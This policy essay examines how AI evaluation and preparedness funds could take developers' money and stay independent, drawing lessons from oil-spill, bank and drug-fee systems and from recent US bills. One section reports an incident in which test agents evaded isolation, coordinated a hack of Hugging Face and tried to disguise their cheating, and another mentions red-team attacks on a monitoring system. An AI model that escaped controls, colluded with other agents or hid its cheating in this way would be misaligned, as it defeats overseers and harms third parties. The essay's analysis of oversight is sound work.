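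Companies that don't join can still use the system but have no vote. They contract for access one well at a time and can cite the system when they apply for permission to drill, as The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership* explains. The 2010 presentation promised them a separate fee scale based on how much they drill in the Gulf of Mexico.

Non-members might worry that the large companies would overcharge them or neglect the kinds of wells they drill. A rival, HWCG, which had 24 members in 2012, gives them some protection. HWCG has no fleet of its own. It pays the marine services company Helix an annual fee to keep equipment available, and its members get credit against the fee for each day they use either of two Helix vessels, according to JPT's *Well integrity/control*. Two-thirds of the Gulf's deepwater operators are now members of HWCG. The Marine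 Well Containment Company has nine members, which do about 70% of the deepwater drilling, according to AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project*. The two groups can coexist because some companies belong to both.

Government rules keep operators paying. Operators that drill on the seabed in the Gulf must show that they have access to a capping stack and people who can install it, according to BSEE, the federal offshore safety regulator. GAO found that every operator that had received a permit under the new rules had signed up with one or both of the groups.

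The rules limit free riding by preventing companies that don't pay from drilling, since nobody could sensibly refuse them help in an emergency. Industry representatives told GAO that companies would make all the necessary equipment available in another disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon.

Public oversight was slower to develop. By early 2012 the Department of the Interior had watched tests of all the Gulf's capping stacks, but it had no regular schedule for inspecting them and had included well containment in only two unannounced drills. Some operators also had to find a separate company to carry the capping stack to the well, so membership didn't guarantee a working response. GAO's findings describe a system in its first year, and the department was already writing procedures to fix some of these gaps. The findings come from documents, tests and interviews, which cannot show how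 well the members would work together in a real blowout.

### Oil companies without a vote

IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the tanker-spill funds as "funded by oil industry, managed by governments". The main fund has 123 member states. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year must contribute (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report how much oil each company received, and the fund bills the companies directly.

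In November 2025 the member states set a total levy of £34.5 million, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. About £8 million of this was for administration and smaller claims, and the rest was for three large spills. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe about £236,000, or 2.4 pence a tonne.

For a large spill, the fund charges everyone who received oil in the year before, whether or not they were connected to the ship, so companies can't reduce their bills by importing less after a disaster. The fund refunds any money it doesn't need. After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the fund collected £118 million and later returned £51.2 million. Refunds give companies some protection against overcharging even without a vote, but the *Erika* contributors waited more than ten years for theirs.

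Companies had no vote in the fund, but they had paid 98% of the contributions due on the reports it received. The member governments, which did have votes, were less reliable. At the end of 2025, 30 of them had failed to file oil reports, and the Dominican Republic's were missing for 26 years. The fund used to have no basis for billing a company without a report, so a company could escape payment because its government hadn't filed one.

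The fund has tried two remedies. Since 2023 its director has been able to bill companies based on estimates. The fund also delays paying any claim from a state's own authorities if the state's reports or its companies' payments are at least two years late. This applied to 16 states at the end of 2025. The fund does not delay payments to fishermen and other private victims, who can't make their government file a report.

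Separating votes from payment also means that some voters have little at stake. In 2024, 38 member states received no oil that counts towards contributions, so no company there owed anything for that year. Ports in India received the largest share, 17% of the total. In November 2025 India proposed a conference to revise the fund's treaty, according to IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025). Only 64 of the 123 member states were present when the November meeting opened, even though they could attend online. Industry groups, including one for oil companies and one for tanker owners, attend only as observers. They can submit papers and speak, and governments review their status every three years.

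An additional fund for very large spills deals with the first problem by giving every member state a financial stake. It treats each state as having received at least a million tonnes of oil, and the state's government must pay for any shortfall. The fund also once capped the share of the levy that one country's companies could owe. Japan received 31.64% of the oil that counted towards the 2006 levy, but its companies paid only 20% of the levy, and companies elsewhere covered the difference. The companies whose payments were capped had no votes in the fund, whereas Intelsat capped a large member's votes but not its payments.

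### Banks without a vote

The Single Resolution Fund collects money before a crisis, with a target of at least 1% of the protected deposits in 21 countries. The Single Resolution Board, a public body, verifies the target each year and decides how much to raise. According to the Board, the fund collected €6.6 billion from 3,512 institutions in 2017, an average of about €1.9 million each. The Board's *Third year SRB will not impose Single Resolution Fund levies* reports that the fund had reached more than €81 billion by the end of 2025. Banks owe no levy for 2026, the third year in a row.

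According to A&O Shearman's *SRB will not impose SRF levies on banks for 2026* (2026), the Board can use the fund only after trying other options, such as making a failing bank's own investors absorb its losses. This requirement helps preserve the fund and makes banks less likely to treat it as free insurance.

Banks have no vote on the levy, but many have challenged it in court. In a non-binding opinion in September 2026, an adviser to the EU's top court concluded that the Board had calculated levies unlawfully, according to MLex's *EU bank-resolution authority erred in calculating bank levies, court opinion says* (2026). EU law capped each year's collection at 12.5%, and the adviser thought the Board had to respect the cap even if that made the target hard to reach. The adviser also concluded that EU governments had exceeded their powers in setting the method for calculating each bank's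 share.

Under a cap like this, a fund that falls behind cannot catch up. Suppose a fund needs €80 billion in eight years and can collect at most 12.5% of that, or €10 billion, each year. If it collects only €8 billion in each of the first four years, it needs €12 billion in each of the last four, which is over the cap. A preparedness levy with an annual ceiling would need a rule for making up earlier shortfalls.

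As with the EU's platform fee, lawsuits did not stop the money coming in, so companies without votes can still be reliable payers.

### What carries over to a body that earns nothing

Intelsat's members accepted large shares because the shares earned a return. A member could get a smaller share only if others agreed to take more. A testing institute or response team has nothing to sell, so few developers would volunteer for a larger share of its costs. For the same reason, Forethought's plan to raise money by selling equity would suit an AGI project but not a response team, which would have no profits to share with investors.

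Giving votes according to use would also work badly for testing. All users of Intelsat's satellites, heavy or light, needed the satellites to be good. But the heaviest user of a testing institute is the developer whose models need the most testing, and that developer may want less testing. Developer C in the earlier example owed 74% of the bill under the Shapley value. With 74% of the votes, C could pass any decision that needed a two-thirds majority on its own, including decisions about its own tests.

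Intelsat's 40% cap would not fix this reliably. If A and B split C's excess votes equally, A would have 23%, B 37% and C 40%. Any two of them could then win a simple majority, so each would have a third of the voting power, although A pays only 6% of the bill. Under a two-thirds rule, B and C could pass motions together, and A would have no power. With so few payers, small changes in the rules can affect voting power more than large changes in what each one pays.

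The Marine Well Containment Company is a better model for a response team. It makes no profit, and its members all want equipment that works because any of them could have the next blowout. The government, not the members, judges whether wells are safe. Massey (2011) told Congress in *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"* that the Department of the Interior and the Coast Guard would continue to lead the response to any incident. AI developers could likewise vote on how to maintain a shared pool of engineers and computing power, while public officials tested models and ordered shutdowns.

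This would work only if governments made access to the pool a condition of operating, as they do in the Gulf. Like the nuclear fee, this condition would be harder to enforce on developers abroad.

The tanker-spill fund raises most of its money after a disaster, which suits compensation better than readiness. Even its general levy went from nothing for 2020 to £12.2 million for 2021, and engineers on standby need to be paid before a spill happens. Direct billing and refunds would still suit an AI levy. So would charging each member government a minimum amount, which would give every voter a reason to avoid waste.

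The bank fund's approach of collecting contributions until a reserve is full would suit money set aside for emergency computing power. Ongoing costs such as salaries are harder to cover this way. If investments earned 3% a year above inflation, it would take $2.8 billion to permanently fund IFP's testing centre, which costs $84 million a year. Developers that entered the market after the fund was full would also benefit without contributing, unless they had to pay an entry fee.

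## Does money buy influence even without a vote?

Banks and oil companies had no vote in the tanker-spill and bank funds, but those funds mostly just collected their money. A testing institute also has to judge the companies that pay for it, which gives them more reason to seek influence by other means. They have at least six:

- Choosing the evaluator. If a developer can pick the most lenient firm, evaluators have a reason to compete on leniency.
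- Renewing the contract. An evaluator that wants next year's work may soften this year's report.
- Earmarking, which means giving money for one purpose only. A developer could pay for tests of hacking ability and nothing for tests of whether its models deceive people.
- Controlling access. Only the developer can open an unreleased model to outsiders, and it can choose which records and staff they see.
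- Offering jobs. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer may not want to offend it.
- Threatening to withdraw, which works best on an institute with one or two large funders.

Money can influence a report even if nobody asks for a favourable one. Suppose an evaluator makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, it costs the evaluator $1 million on average. A softened report costs the evaluator money only if somebody finds out. If exposure has a 2% chance of happening and would lose the evaluator $20 million of other business, the expected cost is $400,000, so softening the report is more profitable. If independent checks raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the expected cost rises to $4 million, which makes the honest report more profitable.

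Credit ratings provide some evidence, because bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who went to work for a company they rated had inflated its rating before they left, but not the ratings of other companies. Job prospects can also have the opposite effect. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later moved to private firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps to demonstrate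 their skill.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Since 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

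The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
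- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the experiment.

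About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Most plants near the limit changed little, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few very dirty plants under the old rules make the average effect look larger. Limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

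These results support changing how auditors work, but they don't show that pooled payment is enough. The experiment also introduced random assignment, higher fees, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses, and it was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for lenient ones even if a pool paid the fees. The best evidence for any single change is that reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the bonuses began, but that comparison is before-and-after, not randomised.

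The pool also differed from an AI levy because the researchers raised the money themselves. The plants under the new rules paid nothing, so the experiment cannot show how auditors behave when the companies they inspect jointly fund the pool.

Repeat checks would also be harder for AI, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough for random assignment to work. Only a handful of groups can examine a frontier AI model in depth, and random assignment might give one of them a problem it doesn't understand.

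### Drug companies and review deadlines

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their own products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. A company now normally owes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. The fee is the same whether the agency approves or rejects the drug, so it gives the FDA no direct reason to favour a particular application.

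The industry has more influence over the terms of the whole system. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with industry. The best-known goal is to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months. The FDA must also consult patients, doctors and scientists, and Congress decides whether to renew the law. But the agency would struggle without the fees. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) estimate in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* that the fees covered about 80% of new-drug reviewers' salaries in 2018.

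The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO report. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so faster reviews weren't necessarily careless. The deadlines are more likely to cause problems.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

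FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, and found no statistically significant link after correcting what they considered errors. Difficult applications may also take longest to decide, so approvals of riskier drugs could cluster just before a deadline even if reviewers don't rush. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

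Even if the deadlines caused some harm, patients may have gained more from getting useful drugs sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. That comparison supports the fee system overall, but it doesn't show that the deadlines were the best way to achieve those gains. Hiring more reviewers without setting strict deadlines might have provided most of the speed with less risk.

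None of these studies shows that industry money bought approval for an unsafe drug. Companies paid for a faster process and helped define what counted as fast. A deadline could cause the same haste even if taxpayers paid for everything. Fees also shaped what the agency neglected, because the law at first did not let the FDA spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress loosened that restriction in 2002 and again in 2007.

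When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI's tests would be riskier, because a developer could release its model if an under-resourced CAISI ran late.

### Earmarked contributions at the World Health Organization

Membership dues once supplied most of the World Health Organization's budget. By the early 2020s they supplied less than a fifth, and most of the rest was voluntary money that donors tied to particular programmes or places. A donor that pays for polio vaccination can make polio a priority without a vote, because WHO cannot spend the money on anything else.

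*WHO's Budgetary Allocations and Burden of Disease* (Stuckler et al., 2008) compared WHO's spending with the harm that different diseases cause. In the 2006–07 budget, 87% of the money went to infectious diseases, 12% to conditions such as heart disease and cancer, and less than 1% to injuries and violence. Voluntary funding matched the burden of disease less closely than the regular budget did. This shows that donors and WHO's members had different priorities, but the donors' priorities were not necessarily worse. Infectious diseases cross borders and are often cheap to prevent, so an international body might reasonably spend more on them than it would if it allocated money by share of deaths.

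The 2014–15 budget is more worrying for emergency preparedness because WHO cut its planned spending on outbreaks and crises by about half, from $469 million to $228 million, shortly before Ebola spread through West Africa. The 2008 financial crisis had reduced WHO's income, so earmarking was not the only cause. But WHO had little money it could move to emergencies when donors preferred other work.

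An earmark matters most when an institute has little other money. Suppose an AI testing institute has $50 million to spend freely and plans to use $20 million of it on cybersecurity tests. If a developer gives $10 million for those tests, the institute can spend $10 million of its own money on something else, and the earmark changes nothing. If the institute has only $10 million of its own and the developer gives $50 million, at least five-sixths of its spending will go to cybersecurity, whatever its staff think is most dangerous.

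WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise dues gradually until they cover half of the core budget. But members that pay dues can still threaten to leave. The United States, long one of WHO's largest funders, announced in January 2025 that it would leave and did so a year later. WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. The cuts affected countries and programmes that had no part in the dispute.

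### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. To study the agents' behaviour, OpenAI invited outsiders from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

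Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they took no payment from OpenAI. They did accept free credits to run its models, and used about $400,000 worth over six days on its premises. If all three worked there every day, and each cost the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a technical employee, their time on site was worth about $27,000. The computing would have cost about 15 times as much at OpenAI's prices.

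The credits paid for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search more than a thousand long transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on that model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Had they received cash instead, they might have chosen a competitor's model, though OpenAI might not have let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

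OpenAI's control over access probably mattered more than the credits. The agreement covered seven questions about the incident, including one OpenAI requested about whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. It left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100.

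Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that a hostile report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this pressure affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR similarly admits that it let companies leave that project without publicity and objected only to the redactions it considered most important.

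Other facts count against the suspicion that OpenAI got a friendly report. The company invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. The published account is unflattering, describing agents that coordinated a hack and tried to disguise their cheating. Wijk and colleagues also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they mark.

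A LessWrong user commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to investigate air crashes. Wijk and colleagues had no such powers, so they could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

METR is stricter about cash than about other support. It relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free computing from them. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. METR's founder, Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* an earlier, less strict policy, under which METR would consider donations from some of those employees as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. Barnes listed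 both these donations and free model access as conflicting incentives.

### Companies that hire their own auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January.

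Gujarat's plants also chose and paid their auditors, but they had to file a report by a fixed date. A developer could keep its promise to the White House by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that never publishes anything, or by hiring a demanding auditor and giving it everything it asks for.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty prevents a developer from abandoning audits after a bad result, but it doesn't guarantee honest ones. Gujarat's plants had also been legally required to have audits for more than a decade when the experiment began. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, the law will create steady demand for auditors, including lenient ones.

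Compulsory audits may also encourage companies to do only what the law requires, which could make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raises both concerns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Some evaluators worry about losing contracts and access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators were saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The remark is second-hand and doesn't identify any report that anyone softened, but it describes the same incentive as the worked example, with access at stake as well as money.

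Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic accepts that this arrangement is not ideal, but justified it by the urgency of the work and said that funding for such evaluations should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It is also talking to METR and other nonprofits about similar work that the nonprofits would fund themselves.

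A developer can also influence evaluations through its control over its own staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If other employees believe the two, they may tell evaluators less, and even an evaluator with a generous contract would miss what they withhold.

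Evaluators themselves disagree about whether to take developers' money:

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other support or limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None accepted | Uses free computing from developers |
| Apollo Research | Asks for payment at market rates | Refuses pay that depends on the result, and other grants from the companies it evaluates |
| Epoch AI | Has taken contracts from xAI and Anthropic | Publishes a list of its clients |
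| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic pays directly | Staff work inside Anthropic |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators need fair pay for the field to become an established industry. Apollo also keeps staff from working on companies in which they have a financial interest. Epoch AI's *Support Us* describes its 2024 work for Anthropic as a small pilot for a new test and its 2025 contract with xAI as model evaluation. Refusing pay that depends on an evaluation's result removes the most direct incentive to bias it, but an evaluator can still want its contract renewed. A public client list lets readers look for bias but doesn't prevent it.

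### When is a conflict of interest evidence of bias?

A conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to skew its findings. Showing that it did so requires comparing them with what an evaluator without the conflict would have found. Duflo and colleagues could do this because they had independent measurements of the same pollutants at the same plants. The drug studies had no such benchmark, so they inferred haste from problems that appeared years later.

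Nobody has published a comparable test of AI evaluators. METR has admitted that its relationships affected some judgement calls. That is stronger evidence of influence than a conflict of interest alone, but it doesn't show that any main conclusion was wrong. METR has also continued to criticise the companies that give it access. In October 2026 it judged Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. The same month, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

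Critical reports don't prove that an evaluator is unbiased either. An evaluator could publish many criticisms and still leave out the one that would have led it to lose access. Readers can't see the claims an evaluator dropped or the questions it agreed not to ask. The restrictions on METR's work at OpenAI are unusually easy to assess because the investigators published them.

The main argument for accepting these conflicts is that there may otherwise be no outside evaluation. Someone without access to OpenAI's records could have studied its public models for months without learning how the agents had organised the attack. If evaluators refused all free computing, only the richest could afford investigations on this scale. Refusing all company contracts could also leave the work to a few groups that donors like, and those donors have their own interests.

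Money is no longer METR's main constraint. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The credits METR used at OpenAI were worth about 0.6% of the new commitments. METR could now pay for its own computing in a similar investigation, which would remove one possible source of influence, but it would still need OpenAI's permission to read the transcripts.

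## How could a preparedness fund take developers' money and stay independent?

A law could require developers to open records such as OpenAI's transcripts to outside investigators. It could also make developers pay for the investigations without letting them choose the investigators. Designing a fund to handle that money involves six choices, starting with whether developers must contribute.

### Compulsory or voluntary money

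A fund financed by a levy doesn't have to please donors who could stop giving. But a levy requires a law, and companies that can't pressure the fund may instead pressure the legislators who set the rate. Voluntary contributions can arrive sooner and support work that no legislature has approved.

Gifts from charities may also tie a fund to AI developers, even though charities have no AI model to protect. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that charities are often closer to the industry than they look. The essay examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, the head of one evaluator, Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and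 ethics and then worked at a philanthropy.

These ties are a reason for suspicion, but the essay doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator softened, and it is partly concerned with appearances. A levy would remove the ties through donors but not those through staff.

### Yearly or multi-year budgets

A yearly budget lets legislators cut waste quickly and respond to new dangers. It also gives anyone who disliked last year's findings an early chance to cut funding, and it makes long contracts for response engineers risky. A multi-year budget gives staff more security, but it may be too small if the danger grows. Its renewal can also turn into bargaining, as when the FDA negotiates its goals with drug companies every five years.

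Overlapping grants would reduce both risks. If a legislature renewed a quarter of the budget each year for a four-year term, a vote against renewal could remove only 25% in the first year. A later legislature can usually cancel grants already promised, so this arrangement would slow a determined cut but not prevent it.

### A pool or direct contracts

Direct contracts between developers and evaluators are quick to arrange, and an evaluator that works with one developer for years gets to know that developer's systems. But the evaluator also has an incentive to please the developer paying it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money instead, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

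A pool can also fail to keep evaluators independent. If most evaluators depend on its grants, none will dare to offend its managers. Even when developers finance the pool jointly, they may share an interest in lenient evaluators, a risk that the Gujarat experiment couldn't test.

American lawmakers have so far mostly preferred direct contracts. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of a law that California's governor signed in September, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, but an audit that follows the state's standards would count as relevant evidence in a later lawsuit.

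The law doesn't specify who selects the organisation, so in practice the company will. It rules out "operational or management dependence" on the company but doesn't mention financial dependence, so an organisation could earn its whole income from one developer unless the agency's criteria forbid it. An earlier version would have created a state commission that charged fees to cover its costs. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission.

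The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter, at least in the version that Obernolte introduced in July. It would require two kinds of review:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. They could pay the auditor, but not according to the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other.
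- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a licensed verification organisation. It would judge at least every six months whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough.

The bill doesn't specify who pays the licensed organisations, but developers would presumably pay, since they would hire them. The bill bans pay that depends on the result only in its section on yearly audits, so regulators would have to extend the ban to the more important reviews. Developers would also pay a registration fee, which could cover only the cost of running the register.

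Licensing would give the government some control over conflicts of interest. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could license only organisations that had demonstrated their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and could revoke the licence if they lost that independence. Applicants would have to report their funding and check their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The bill doesn't define independence, so regulators would have to decide whether an evaluator is disqualified by free computing from a developer, or by a grant from a charity whose donor owns AI shares.

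Of these texts, only an amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) gives pooled money a definite role. Large developers would have to engage an independent evaluator at least every 120 days. The evaluator could not depend financially on the developer and would have to tell the state's attorney general who was funding the work. The attorney general would provide public money or arrange a pool, and a developer could pay the evaluator only if no such source existed.

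This order of preference is sensible, but the details could keep it from working. Evaluations would start in January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year to produce a plan, so developers would probably pay at first. The pool would depend on the legislature to provide money, because the attorney general would have no power to charge developers. It is also unclear from the text whether even a small public grant would end developers' right to pay. If it did, evaluators could lose their main income and get little public money to replace it.

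Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's proposed framework, would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. The summary doesn't explain how governments and companies would split the cost, or who would distribute the money.

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the text leaves open |
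|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California law) | Not specified; in practice the company | The company may | Whether an evaluator can depend on one client |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The developer, from a licensed list for the largest companies' safety reviews | The developer may pay the yearly auditor | Who pays licensed organisations; what independence means |
| Massachusetts Senate amendment | The developer | Public or pooled money if available, otherwise the developer may | Whether a small grant ends developers' right to pay |
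| Anthropic's framework, in summary | The developer | Governments and industry should ensure funding | Each side's share; who distributes the money |

Only the California measure is law. The Massachusetts Senate adopted its amendment in July, but the House version of the bill has no AI provisions, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Anthropic supports the proposal. OpenAI objects that such frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

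The FRONTIER Act's limits on new state rules also cover independent evaluation, so the original bill could block the Massachusetts requirements even if they pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead with the less restrictive version without Obernolte.

### Who assigns the evaluators

All four texts leave the choice to the company, at least in practice. The best argument for this is that evaluators who compete for clients have a reason to improve. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, expects competing organisations to improve their methods and the government to remove those whose work fails in practice.

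Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects government-certified AI auditors to compete on speed and cost. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take bundles of loans to whichever credit-rating agency would call them safe. The agencies were government-certified too, but their penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

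The FRONTIER Act offers a partial solution. An organisation that verified a model could lose its licence if the model turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent if such failures take years to appear. More usefully, the under secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to check earlier findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements.

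Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Scholl points out that it would also destroy the competition that supporters of licensing count on, because evaluators would get work regardless of their quality. A fund could restore some competition by giving better evaluators a higher chance of being assigned. With four qualified evaluators, the one whose findings held up best in repeat checks might have a 40% chance of each assignment, and the others 30%, 20% and 10%.

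Random assignment would do less to correct a bias that all the evaluators share. If Bak-Coleman is right that they have donors and career paths in common, picking one evaluator over another may change little. The fund would need to help some evaluators from outside that network get started, a task the Massachusetts amendment also gives the attorney general.

### Who sits on the board

Government appointees answer to the public, but a new government can replace them with loyalists. Developers' representatives understand the technology, but they would be supervising tests of their own products. Even a minority of industry members could decide votes when the other members were closely divided, as in the earlier voting examples. Independent experts avoid some of these problems, but few people both know frontier models well and have never worked for a developer or taken money from one.

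Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Such a body could write technical standards quickly. It would be less suited to investigating an incident at one of its members, since the others may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment if they have an incident themselves.

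Long, staggered terms offer some protection from governments. If a board has nine members with six-year terms, and three terms end every two years, a president could appoint six members in four years. With nine-year terms, one ending each year, a president could appoint only four, one short of a majority. This works only if the president can't dismiss members early.

Developers can contribute their knowledge without having seats on the fund's board. SB 813 requires California's agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have a reason to correct one another's self-serving claims, but they may all exaggerate how difficult a test is if none of them wants it.

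### Who may start an emergency response

Calling in engineers and ordering a company to switch off its model need different rules. A false alarm costs little, so many parties can be allowed to call in the engineers, as the earlier example showed. A shutdown order can cost a company billions of dollars, so it should come from an official accountable to courts and voters.

The FRONTIER Act covers only shutdown orders. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds by any other route. A licensed evaluator that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

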